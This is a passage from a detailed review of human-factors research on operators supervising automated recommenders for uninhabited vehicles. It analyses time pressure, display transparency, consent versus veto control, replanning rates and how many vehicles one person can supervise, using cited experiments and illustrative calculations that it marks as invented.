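The fuller display may also have reduced a different type of mistake from the one the deadline caused. Tatasciore and colleagues note that the display's benefit in this experiment came more from higher hit rates than from higher correct rejection rates, and that it made participants more inclined to agree. If the deadline mainly made people miss wrong advice, a display that mainly helped them accept good advice would leave most of those errors uncorrected.

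Decision times might have shown whether participants ran out of time or stopped early. But Tatasciore and Loft manipulated decision time, so the group left the experiment out of its pooled analysis of decision times. A better test would use several time limits, perhaps from 8 to 30 seconds. If missing information is the problem, correct rejections should rise with each extra second until people have time to compare every factor, and then level off.

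### Deadlines in visual search

A decision aid can sometimes keep time pressure from making people less accurate. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search a simulated medical image for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable decision aid. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in one experiment and from block to block in another. In both, high time pressure made people who worked alone worse at telling whether a target was present, but it did not harm performance with the aid.

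Rieger and Manzey tracked people's searches with the mouse and found that they searched less under time pressure and also when they had an automated aid. They appeared to follow the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly, and the aid did not make them better at searching quickly. At both levels of time pressure, the person and the aid together had lower sensitivity than the aid alone.

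That last finding helps explain why the deadline did no harm. If people using an aid do worse than the aid alone, their disagreements with it lower accuracy on average, so a deadline that makes them disagree less often may not reduce accuracy. The invented figures below compare this case with one where checking helps.

| | Advice right 80% of the time | Advice right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
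| Accuracy when the person checks | 90% | 93% |
| Accuracy when the person accepts without checking | 80% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy if they check 90% of cases | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| Overall accuracy if they check 50% of cases | 85.0% | 94.0% |

Checking less often loses four points in the first case and gains almost one in the second. The UV management task is closer to the first case. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people with the recommender did better than the recommender alone, so performance on this task can drop when a deadline prevents people from checking.

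*Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), a conference paper by Rice and colleagues, addressed the idea that people can benefit from depending on automation when time is short. A similar effect can occur without automation. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), time pressure led people to predict the more likely outcome more often, which improved their performance. An operator who accepts advice from a recommender that is usually right is also choosing the more likely outcome.

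Aids don't always offset the effects of time pressure, even in visual search. Salatino and colleagues describe another experiment by Rieger and Manzey, in which people had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. Time pressure hurt performance with and without the aid, and people agreed with many of its wrong recommendations.

In another luggage experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, people were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. Overall, they were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%), so the aid is unlikely to help people who are short of time.

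In that experiment, accuracy was 9.4 points lower under high time pressure when a target was present, but only 4.0 points lower when there was none. We would expect this difference if people ran out of time to search and answered that nothing was there. An operator who accepts a plan after finding no mistake in the first two factors they check is doing much the same thing.

### Cadets and officers with four seconds to decide

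Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers from the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies, based on the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure. They had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks and 4 seconds in others. In some conditions, an AI recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario but before they made their final decision.

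Attacking was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the rest, which the researchers called moral scenarios, an attack would eliminate enemies but probably harm civilians or infrastructure, and holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where it was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the moral ones.

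The researchers report a significant effect on the percentage of attacks only for the type of scenario, although they had expected time pressure to change participants' decisions by making them rely more on the AI. They also found differences in how responsible participants felt, measured on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Condition | Average feeling of responsibility |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.2 |
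| With AI | 69.1 |
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.3 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.8 |

The lower ratings under time pressure don't justify Salatino and colleagues' suggestion that pressure may lead to overreliance. People can feel less responsible for a four-second decision simply because they had less time to think about it, whether or not they followed any advice.

The percentage of attacks doesn't measure reliance either. If the AI persuaded participants to attack in some moral scenarios and to hold back in just as many others, the percentage would stay the same. We would need to know how often participants followed the advice, and how often they followed it when it was wrong. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis of attacks included only 28 of the 36 participants. The experiment is good evidence that AI advice and short deadlines make military personnel feel slightly less responsible,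 but it provides little evidence about whether they check the advice.

### Adding a second task

A busy operator may have reason to hurry even without a fixed deadline. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023) had participants do the UV management task both alone and alongside other work, which they did without automated help. The other work made participants less accurate at using the recommender, slowed their decisions, and increased their workload.

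The fuller display improved accuracy when participants had only the UV task. When they also had other work, it made them trust the recommender more, decide faster, and become more inclined to agree with it, which Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft interpret as greater reliance on the recommender.

The result for time pressure was different. The fuller display still helped under the 12-second limit, although it did not make up for the lost time. With a second task, participants seem to have used it to finish sooner rather than to judge the advice better. Tatasciore and colleagues group the two results as cases where transparency did not offset the effects of difficult conditions. The difference matters to designers, though, because the second-task result suggests that a fuller display may encourage busy operators to agree with the advice.

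One possible reason is that saving time is more useful when there is something else to do. Under a fixed limit, participants had no other work to do in the seconds they saved, but with a second task they could use those seconds for it. Accepting more advice unchecked would be the right choice if the time saved did more good on the second task. To judge this, we would need to weigh participants' gains on that task against the errors they let through.

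Divided attention could also make the checks themselves worse. An operator who is called away while comparing the factors has to remember which ones they have already compared. Interruptions may cause more problems with a fuller display, because the operator has more to keep track of. One simple remedy to test would be letting operators mark each factor as they check it.

People may also need good control of their attention to benefit from the extra information. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) reports that higher transparency improved accuracy only for participants with better attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. A second task could plausibly leave most people with too little attention to use the fuller display well, but a difference between people does not prove that the same person would lose the benefit when busy.

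### Paying to check

Most of these experiments measure checking indirectly, through people's accuracy or speed. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured it more directly. Participants chose between uninhabited vehicles, advised by a recommender that was sometimes wrong. They could verify the advice with a calculator, but each use reduced their pay. Financial incentives made some decisions riskier than others, and display transparency varied between participants.

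When the risk was high, participants verified the advice more often and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. They also reported a higher workload. Loft and colleagues argue that the extra work was not necessarily a problem, because participants caught more of the recommender's mistakes.

Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less. They were no more accurate than those with the less transparent display, and their workload was about the same. High risk slowed decisions only with the less transparent display.

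A simple rule can explain why risk increased verification and transparency reduced it. If the calculator always reveals the right answer, it is worth using when

(chance of choosing wrongly without it) × (loss from a wrong choice) > (price of using it).

Suppose the calculator costs 5 cents, and a wrong choice costs 10 cents on a low-risk mission and 40 cents on a high-risk one. Suppose also that the fuller display halves the chance of a wrong choice.

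| Display | Chance of choosing wrongly without the calculator | Expected loss, low risk | Expected loss, high risk | When the calculator is worth 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparent | 20% | 2 cents | 8 cents | High-risk missions only |
| More transparent | 10% | 1 cent | 4 cents | Never |

On this account, the fuller display gives participants some of the calculator's help for free, so they use it less and save money instead of using both to become more accurate. Loft and colleagues regard both the reduced verification and the faster decisions as benefits.

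However, participants would also stop paying for the calculator if the display only made them feel more certain. They should then accept more wrong advice once they stop verifying, whereas a display that really helps people find mistakes would let them give up the calculator without losing accuracy. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by removing the calculator on some missions and comparing people's accuracy with each display.

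Giving up the calculator is also risky, because a calculation from the raw task information can expose mistakes that the recommender's display repeats.

High stakes do not always justify a greater willingness to override. If a high-risk mission makes wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting advice each four times as harmful, the ratio between the two harms stays the same, and so does the best response bias (c) for an operator with a given sensitivity. Better information, however, becomes more valuable. The additional verification in this experiment suggests that participants sought better information rather than simply becoming more suspicious of the recommender.

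### When higher stakes made no difference

In the first experiment of their 2025 study, Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method to vary risk. A red "High" or blue "Low" label marked each mission. Participants knew that choosing the wrong vehicle would reduce their bonus, especially on high-risk missions. The researchers expected participants to choose the fuller display more often when risk was high, and thought accuracy might also improve.

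Participants chose the fuller display on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that was not significant (p = .10). Risk also had no significant effect on hit rate, correct rejection rate, sensitivity, response bias or decision time.

The experiment would probably have detected a difference of six percentage points or more in the rate of correct rejections between the two risk levels, but could easily have missed one of two or three. If half the missions were high-risk, each participant saw about 15 wrong recommendations at each risk level. If participants overrode about 70% of these, chance alone would give the average difference across the 73 participants a standard error of about two percentage points.

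Participants may not have cared much about the risk. The maximum bonus was 30 Australian dollars for 150 missions, or an average of 20 cents a mission. Tatasciore and colleagues can't rule this explanation out but consider it unlikely, because the same method had worked for Loft and colleagues. Tatasciore's team also cites other studies in which higher risk increased verification or accuracy.

I think the calculator is a more likely reason for the difference.

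In the earlier experiment, participants who were concerned about a mission had an obvious way to improve their decision, because they could pay to verify the advice. In the 2025 experiment, participants who wanted to be more careful could only study the screen more closely, and Tatasciore and colleagues had no direct record of whether they did. Choosing the fuller display is weak evidence of checking, because people can check advice against the map with either display.

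The price may also have mattered. Participants who have to decide whether a calculation is worth the money must think about how serious a mistake would be on that mission. If they can look at everything for free, nothing prompts them to think about this, and they may settle into one way of working for every mission. The similar decision times at both levels of risk fit this explanation, but they would also fit if participants were already checking as carefully as they could on every mission.

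In the 2025 experiment, participants had at most 24 seconds for each decision after the preview. Participants typically finish such missions well within that time, so the limit probably did not stop them from taking longer over risky ones. A further experiment could add a paid calculator to some blocks of the task and leave the risk labels and bonuses unchanged. This would show whether people respond to high stakes only when they have a separate way to check.

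## Does it matter whether the operator must approve a plan or can only veto it?

High stakes give operators a reason to check more, but a busy operator still won't check every recommendation. Unchecked recommendations wait for approval under management by consent but go ahead under management by exception.

### What silence does

Suppose a recommender is right 80% of the time, and the operator has time to judge only 60% of its recommendations. Of those they judge, they accept 92% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones. These figures are invented, and the calculations based on them do not come from any published study.

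Out of 100 recommendations, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The operator judges 48 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, which leaves 32 right and 8 wrong recommendations unanswered. None of those 40 goes ahead under consent, whereas all of them do under exception. The table gives the results per 100 recommendations, including when the operator has more or less time.

| Share judged | Rule | Wrong plans carried out | Right plans not carried out |
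|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Either | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 60% | Consent | 4.2 | 35.8 |
| 60% | Exception | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| 30% | Consent | 2.1 | 57.9 |
| 30% | Exception | 16.1 | 1.9 |

Requiring approval and allowing only a veto give the same result if the operator judges every plan. As the operator gets busier and judges fewer plans, a system that needs approval does less, while a system that acts unless vetoed carries out more of the recommender's plans without review.

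When the operator judges 60%, switching from consent to exception lets through 8 more wrong plans and saves 32 right ones. Exception is therefore better unless carrying out a wrong plan does more than four times as much harm as failing to carry out a right one. The operator's skill doesn't affect this threshold, because both rules treat judged recommendations the same way. It depends only on how reliable the unanswered advice is:

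break-even harm ratio = chance the advice is right ÷ chance it is wrong

A recommender that is right 65% of the time makes about 1.9 right recommendations for every wrong one. The ratio is 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Sending the wrong camera aircraft to look at a dinghy may waste only a few minutes and some fuel, so giving the operator only a veto is probably better even with a mediocre recommender. If striking the wrong target is hundreds of times worse than missing the right one, requiring the operator's approval is better even with a recommender that is right 99% of the time.

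In the calculation, each plan is either carried out or lost. In practice, an operator may approve a plan a minute late, so requiring approval does less harm when the task can wait. An operator may also be able to call back an aircraft that left by mistake, so allowing only a veto does less harm.

The break-even calculation also assumes that the operator judges the same share of recommendations under both rules. Management by exception could leave more time for checking, because the operator has to respond only when they disagree. But it could also make checking easier to skip, because the vehicles keep moving when the operator stops looking. If it cut the share judged from 60% to 30%, the break-even ratio would drop from 4 to about 2.9.

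A system could also use both rules. If the recommender can accurately label its advice as 90% or 60% likely to be right, the break-even ratios are 9 and 1.5. When carrying out a wrong plan does four times as much harm as missing a right one, the system should carry out the 90% recommendations unless the operator objects, and wait for approval on the 60% ones.

### Four aircraft and a thirty-second veto

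*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested a form of management by exception with 12 people, nine of them Air Force officers or members of an officer training corps. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft with 19 targets to strike in 30 minutes. The aircraft flew themselves. Each target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, then a 20-second window for firing it, and an aircraft that did not fire in time missed its target.

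The researchers built four versions of the software and assigned three people to each.

| Version | Help with the schedule | Who arms and fires |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times | The operator |
| Passive | A colour-coded timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for which deadlines to delay | The operator |
| Super active | The timeline | The computer, unless the operator vetoes it |

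In the super active version, a box that let the operator cancel the action appeared up to 30 seconds before the computer armed or fired a weapon. Everyone completed one mission with 7 unexpected changes and another with 13. In each mission, two or three of these changes were messages that removed a target from the list. The computer would still strike that target unless the operator intervened.

In the busier mission, the veto group scored significantly higher than the active group, but not significantly higher than the other two. Its aircraft also spent the least time waiting for the operator.

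Most of the waiting across all four versions happened because operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed them. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. Waiting for the operator to finish with another aircraft accounted for only 5% and 11%. If operators miss approval requests in the same way, a quicker approval button would do little to reduce the delays under consent.

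Operators wrongly struck eight targets, seven of them in the busier mission. The manual and veto groups made more of these errors than the other two, but the differences were not significant. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the veto group had become complacent and left the firing to the computer.

So few strikes give this conclusion only weak support. The three people in the veto group nominally faced 15 removed targets in total, and the researchers count 13 occasions when they correctly cancelled arming or firing. The manual group made the most errors, and complacency about automatic firing can't explain them because that group had no automatic firing.

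The scoring also favoured automatic firing. Operators lost 45 points for a wrongful strike, the same as for missing an average target. Each mission had 19 valid targets and only two or three removed ones, so there were roughly 6 to 10 times as many chances to miss a target as to strike wrongly. Under those conditions, a score that penalises both mistakes equally will usually favour a system that fires by default. Mitchell and colleagues call the wrongful strikes "catastrophic", and a heavier penalty for them could have changed the ranking of the four versions.

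The researchers left out a consent version, in which the computer would prepare each strike and wait for approval, because they considered it similar to the veto version. The two are similar when the operator responds to every strike, but when the operator doesn't respond, the veto version fires and the consent version does not. The experiment therefore shows that automatic firing with a veto can keep a tight schedule, but not whether it is better than consent.

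### When consent did better

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, consent (the operator must approve a plan) and exception (the operator can only veto it). Twelve participants supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft in a search for targets. Their decision aid was right either 95% or 100% of the time, and the researchers did not tell them which. Participants performed better under consent than under manual control or exception.

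This result could be consistent with the earlier calculation, which gave a break-even ratio of 19 for a 95% reliable aid. If participants had time to respond to almost every recommendation, what happened when they didn't respond would rarely have mattered, and the results would have depended mainly on how well each rule kept them checking. The usual explanation is similar. It holds that manual control gave participants no relief from their workload, while management by exception let them lose track of what the aircraft were doing.

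The advantage of consent was less clear in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a larger and more recent experiment by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022). They analysed data from 41 people who each completed four five-minute surveillance missions with four simulated aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves and photographed possible targets, each of which had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. Participants also had to pick a convoy route with no enemies on it.

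Each participant did one mission under each of four arrangements:

- **Manual:** the participant chose every label without help.
- **Advice:** the software suggested a label, and the participant selected one from a menu.
- **Consent:** the software had already selected a label in the menu, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the software applied the label straight away, and the participant could change it afterwards.

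The veto in the 2022 experiment let participants correct a label after the software had applied it, whereas the operator in the MIT experiment had to act before the computer did.

| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
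| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Participants had higher accuracy, lower stress and lower workload under consent and veto than under the other two arrangements. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

The gap between advice and consent is surprisingly large, given that the main difference was whether the software had already selected the label. Participants had five minutes to handle about 24 photographs, or one every 12 or 13 seconds, so saving a few seconds on each may have mattered. The wording also differed. Under advice, participants read that an aircraft "thinks" a target is an enemy, and under consent they read that it had "marked" the target as one. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" may have made participants doubt the software more.

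They conclude that consent was the best arrangement overall, partly because participants corrected fewer of the software's wrong labels under veto. But each mission had only two wrong labels, and the researchers report no statistical test of this difference. They also excluded six people with unusual trust ratings or unusual numbers of manually taken photographs, which may have removed some of those who relied on the software most or least.

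Participants seem to have corrected few of the software's mistakes under either consent or veto. In each mission, the software missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two others. If the accuracy score counted all 26, a participant who confirmed every label and found neither missed target would get 22 right, or 85%. Participants averaged about 23 under both rules, which suggests they corrected about one of the four mistakes.

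An accuracy of 89% under consent also means that participants confirmed nearly all the labels in time. This experiment, like the one by Ruff and colleagues, therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an operator is too busy to respond.

### Why the results differ

Exception did best in the MIT experiment, did worse than consent in Ruff and colleagues' experiment, and was about as accurate as consent in the 2022 one. The contrast with Ruff's result surprised Mitchell and colleagues, who considered their active version the closest match to consent. But in that version the computer gave advice about deadlines, and operators still armed and fired every weapon themselves, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well operators would have done if they had only needed to approve strikes the computer had prepared.

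The consequences of a slow response also differed. In the MIT experiment, an operator who was 20 seconds late could permanently lose a target, which favours a system that acts by itself. In the 2022 experiment, unconfirmed labels stayed in a list, and participants could return to them.

A more direct comparison would give operators the same recommendations under both rules and gradually add other work until they could judge only some of the recommendations. Researchers would need to record which recommendations each operator opened. They should also report wrong plans carried out and right plans not carried out separately, since a combined score depends on how much harm each error is assumed to do.

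### Changing the plan

Operators can also change a plan instead of accepting or vetoing it. Operators in the MIT veto group stopped a strike 13 times but used the veto box for only 5 of those times. Otherwise, they generally removed the target from the aircraft's route, which took more steps but corrected the plan instead of only cancelling the next action. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that these operators understood the situation and weren't just reacting to the box.

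Changing the plan can also take up too much of an operator's attention. The active version highlighted busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested which deadlines to delay. The operator had to request each delay, and the simulation approved it with a probability that depended on how many seconds remained before the deadline (t):

chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance of approval, compared with 49% at five minutes and 6% at 30 seconds. Operators knew only that earlier requests were more likely to succeed. They often kept asking until the last moment, while other aircraft needed their attention. They also overlooked that a delay at one target would make the aircraft late for the next.

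The active group did worst in the busier mission. Mitchell and colleagues think the highlighted problems led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes. The result comes from only three people, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be specific to their design, which put no limit on how many problems it could highlight at once.

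### How often to ask for a new plan

Later work from the same laboratory looked at software that repeatedly proposes a new schedule for a whole group of vehicles. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues explain that such software still needs a person because automated planners may fail to respond to events that emerge during the mission, even though they allocate tasks faster than people can.

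The more often the software prompts the operator for a decision, the less time the operator has for anything else. If comparing a proposed schedule with the current one takes 15 seconds, a prompt every two minutes would take up an eighth of the operator's time, and a prompt every 30 seconds would take up half.

In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) tested three rates of replanning in a simulation with several types of vehicle. The vehicles formed a decentralised network, dividing tasks among themselves instead of taking every order from a central computer. Rapid replanning could give operators a high workload, and the whole system then performed worse.

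Operators who ignored the prompts and often asked for new plans on their own initiative had a higher workload, and their vehicles achieved less. People with video game experience tended to work with the software more and did better, while those with negative attitudes toward uninhabited aircraft tended to do worse.

These links do not prove that following the prompts improved performance. Struggling operators may have asked for new plans because their current ones were failing. Experienced players may have done better because they were quicker with the controls. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly limit how often some operators can request a new plan.

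Frequent replanning could plausibly harm the group, though, because each new schedule can send a vehicle elsewhere before it has finished its current task. An aircraft that turns back 40 seconds into a one-minute flight has wasted most of the trip, even if its new task is slightly more valuable. An operator who compares only the new destinations will overlook this lost time.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings found that most operators changed how often the software prompted them and kept their workload under control by doing so. But the starting rate influenced the rates they chose for the rest of the mission, and those who started with more frequent prompts had significantly lower system performance. Designers should therefore choose the initial rate carefully, even if operators can change it.

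*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, which appears to describe the same experiment, instead reports that operators favoured particular intervals regardless of the interval they started with. Both findings can be true if operators moved toward their preferred interval but did not reach it. More replanning led the vehicles to destroy more targets but track them less well, so the best replanning rate may depend on which matters more in a given mission.

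### What operators hear beforehand

What operators hear about scheduling software before a mission can affect how willingly they accept its schedules. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning primed three groups of operators to start with different levels of trust in the software. Frequent video game players tended to trust it too much. Among these players, system performance was about 10% better for those primed to trust the software less than for those primed to trust it more.

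This complicates the 2010 finding that people with video game experience did better because they worked with the software more. Working with the software may help up to a point, after which people begin to accept schedules they should have changed. But the 10% difference comes from a subgroup, so it would need to be replicated before anyone used it to select or train operators.

Lower trust would not help everyone. An operator who already rejects too many good schedules would probably do worse if warned about the scheduler's mistakes. Operators might benefit more from an accurate description of when the scheduler fails, such as when its data don't include a new threat. They could then keep accepting routine schedules and check more closely when those conditions arise.

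### Changing what the software aims for

When the recommender keeps making the same kind of mistake, an operator may have to correct one plan after another. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues propose letting operators instead change the objective function, the formula the scheduler uses to compare plans. Designers normally fix its factors and their weights in advance.

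In the harbour example, suppose the software scores each aircraft out of 100 for how quickly it can reach the dinghy and for how well the remaining vehicles would cover the other sites.

| | Speed | Coverage | Total with weights of 80% and 20% | Total with weights of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 | 90 | 20 | 76 | 62 |
| Aircraft 3 | 70 | 90 | 74 | 78 |

With the original weights, the software recommends aircraft 2 and leaves the main gate unwatched. If the operator gives coverage more weight, it recommends aircraft 3. The change also carries over to later recommendations, so the operator won't have to reject the same mistake again.

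The change could also cause new mistakes. If the operator forgets to restore the weights once a guard has arrived at the gate, the software may keep sending slower aircraft unnecessarily. Under management by exception, it would do so without waiting for approval. New weights also can't correct factual errors. If the software has no data showing that aircraft 2 has a low battery, it will overrate that aircraft whatever the weights are, and the operator will still have to check the battery level and change the plan directly.

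## How many vehicles can one person supervise and still check the advice?

Noticing that a plan needs correcting takes time, and each extra vehicle adds more plans to check. Engineers have a standard way to estimate how many vehicles one person can manage, but they developed it for robots that need new instructions from time to time, so it has to be adapted for an operator checking advice.

### Neglect time and interaction time

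Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle keeps performing acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a robot that drives in the direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time ends when it stops there and waits.

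Suppose a patrol aircraft can fly alone for four minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator can give a minute each to four other aircraft before the first one needs attention again. The operator can therefore keep five aircraft going. In general:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

The fraction counts the other vehicles the operator can serve while one runs alone, and the 1 is that vehicle itself.

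Fan-out can rise without more getting done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so slowing it down raises its neglect time without making it more useful. Detailed instructions might let a robot work alone for longer, but they could take so long to write that the operator gains nothing.

Interaction time and neglect time also depend on the operator. Someone with more robots has more to remember, so each interaction takes longer. Someone who distrusts a robot intervenes sooner, which shortens its neglect time. An operator who distrusts a recommender may therefore manage fewer vehicles than a more trusting colleague with identical vehicles.

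Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead calculate it from how long robots stay active and from fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep busy. If each robot's full cycle lasts five minutes and a person keeps five robots busy, each robot takes about a minute of that person's effort per cycle. This method is useful for comparing two interfaces, but it can't predict fan-out before anyone has tried the system. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older models are too optimistic, partly because their variables don't separate what the robot can do from how the person behaves.

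### Vehicles that wait for attention

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time vehicles spend waiting (WT). A vehicle may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs anything. The new estimate is:

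fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The vehicle also waits while the operator works out and enters a solution, but the formula already counts that as interaction time. The table applies the formula to the patrol aircraft, using invented waiting times.

| Waiting time for each interaction | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240/60 + 1 | 5.0 |
| 30 seconds in a queue | 240/90 + 1 | 3.7 |
| 30 seconds in a queue and 60 seconds unnoticed | 240/150 + 1 | 2.6 |

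Cummings and Mitchell applied both formulas to the busier mission in the MIT four-aircraft experiment described earlier. Including waiting time lowered the estimates by 36% to 67%, depending on the software version. The drop was 36% even in the veto version, because operators still failed to notice some aircraft that needed attention.

The size of these drops is uncertain, partly because only three people used each version. The formula also counts a minute of waiting as a minute of work. When an aircraft waits in a queue, the operator is working on another aircraft, and the formula already counts that time as interaction time. The waiting term is better understood as a penalty for slow service than as a strict derivation. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit and say it is not meant to predict exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

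Waiting times also depend on the number of vehicles. A wait measured with four aircraft would probably be longer with eight and shorter with two, so a designer can't use one measurement for every fleet size.

The measure of lost awareness may have counted some careful checking as inattention. The researchers recorded lost awareness when an aircraft needed attention and the operator was inactive, judging activity from mouse clicks and the software's records. An operator who sat still for twenty seconds comparing a plan with the map could look the same as one who had noticed nothing. However, operators had clearly lost awareness when they forgot aircraft and left them circling over their targets.

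### How firm is the 70% limit?

Researchers often recommend keeping an operator's utilisation, the share of time spent busy with tasks, below about 70%. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace this figure to three studies. In a 1978 study of simulated air traffic control, Schmidt found that delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70%, and a 2010 study by Cummings and colleagues found a similar effect with several uninhabited aircraft.

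Queueing theory predicts that delays will climb steeply as people get busier. If checks all take the same time and requests arrive at random, the average wait before a check begins is:

average wait = length of a check × utilisation ÷ (2 × (1 − utilisation))

If each check takes 13.5 seconds, the average wait is about 7 seconds at 50% utilisation, 16 seconds at 70%, 27 seconds at 80% and 61 seconds at 90%. The wait grows faster as utilisation rises, but there is no sudden jump at 70%. How busy an operator can acceptably be depends on how long the vehicles can wait, so someone supervising surveillance aircraft circling a field could be busier than someone supervising interceptors.

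Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own experiment either. Twenty-eight students set the speeds of incoming simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. They worked for 75 seconds to 4 minutes at a time, after breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds. Their chance of an error rose roughly linearly, from about 30% at 50% utilisation to 36% at 90%.

However, Lee and colleagues calculated utilisation as the share of time worked since the start of the last break. Students at "50%" and "90%" utilisation were both working without pause and differed only in how recently they had rested. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how errors build up after a break than about how much spare time an operator needs.

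The strongest evidence that performance worsens gradually as operators get busier comes from *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010). In an experiment with 74 participants and a mixed group of vehicles, busier operators left vehicles waiting longer. When a computer simulation of the task included this relationship, it matched the data more closely and made better predictions for other teams of vehicles.

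These studies measured delays, collisions and mission performance, but not how often busy operators accepted wrong advice. To keep delays short, it is reasonable to plan for operators to be busy no more than 70% of the time. But they might start skipping checks well before they reach that level, because checking less carefully is one way to stay below it.

### A calculation for checking instead of steering

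Suppose each vehicle produces one recommendation every five minutes and the operator does nothing but check them. At 70% utilisation, the operator has 210 seconds for checks in each five-minute period. The number of vehicles is then:

vehicles = utilisation × time between recommendations ÷ length of a check

One person can supervise 15 vehicles if each check takes 13.5 seconds (210/13.5 = 15.6), or 11 if each takes 18 seconds (210/18 = 11.7). In the UV management task, decisions took about 13.5 seconds on average with the 90% reliable recommender and about 18 seconds with the 65% reliable one. The vehicle numbers were calculated for this reference, and no experiment has tested them.

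The number of vehicles depends heavily on how often recommendations arrive. If each vehicle produces one every two minutes, the same operator can check the recommendations from only 6 vehicles with the shorter checks or 4 with the longer ones.

Fifteen and eleven are also upper bounds for someone who checks at this speed, because a real operator has other work. The next table shows the effect of two plausible additions. The first is an extra 5 seconds per check to find the right vehicle and remember what it was doing. The second is work such as radio calls and reading imagery, which takes 40% of the operator's time and leaves 30% for checking.

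| Assumptions | 13.5-second checks | 18-second checks |
|---|---|---|
| Only checking | 15 vehicles | 11 vehicles |
| 5 more seconds per check | 11 | 9 |
| Other work takes 40% of the time | 6 | 5 |
| Both | 4 | 3 |

Each check will probably also take longer as the fleet grows. Participants in the UV management task compared only two vehicles. An operator with fifteen may have to compare the recommended vehicle with fourteen others, or at least with those near enough to do the job. Suppose a check takes 7.5 seconds plus 3 seconds for each vehicle compared, or 13.5 seconds for two. If the operator has to compare the whole fleet every time, the limit drops from 15 vehicles to 7. A display that ruled out unsuitable vehicles could avoid much of this work, but the operator would be relying on the software to rule out the right ones.

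Recommendations also tend to arrive together, so an operator whose utilisation averages 70% over an hour can still be overloaded for short periods. If fog forces the recommender to replan for all fifteen vehicles at once, the operator won't start the last check until more than three minutes later. Under management by exception with a fifteen-second veto, the operator would finish only one check before the other fourteen plans went ahead.

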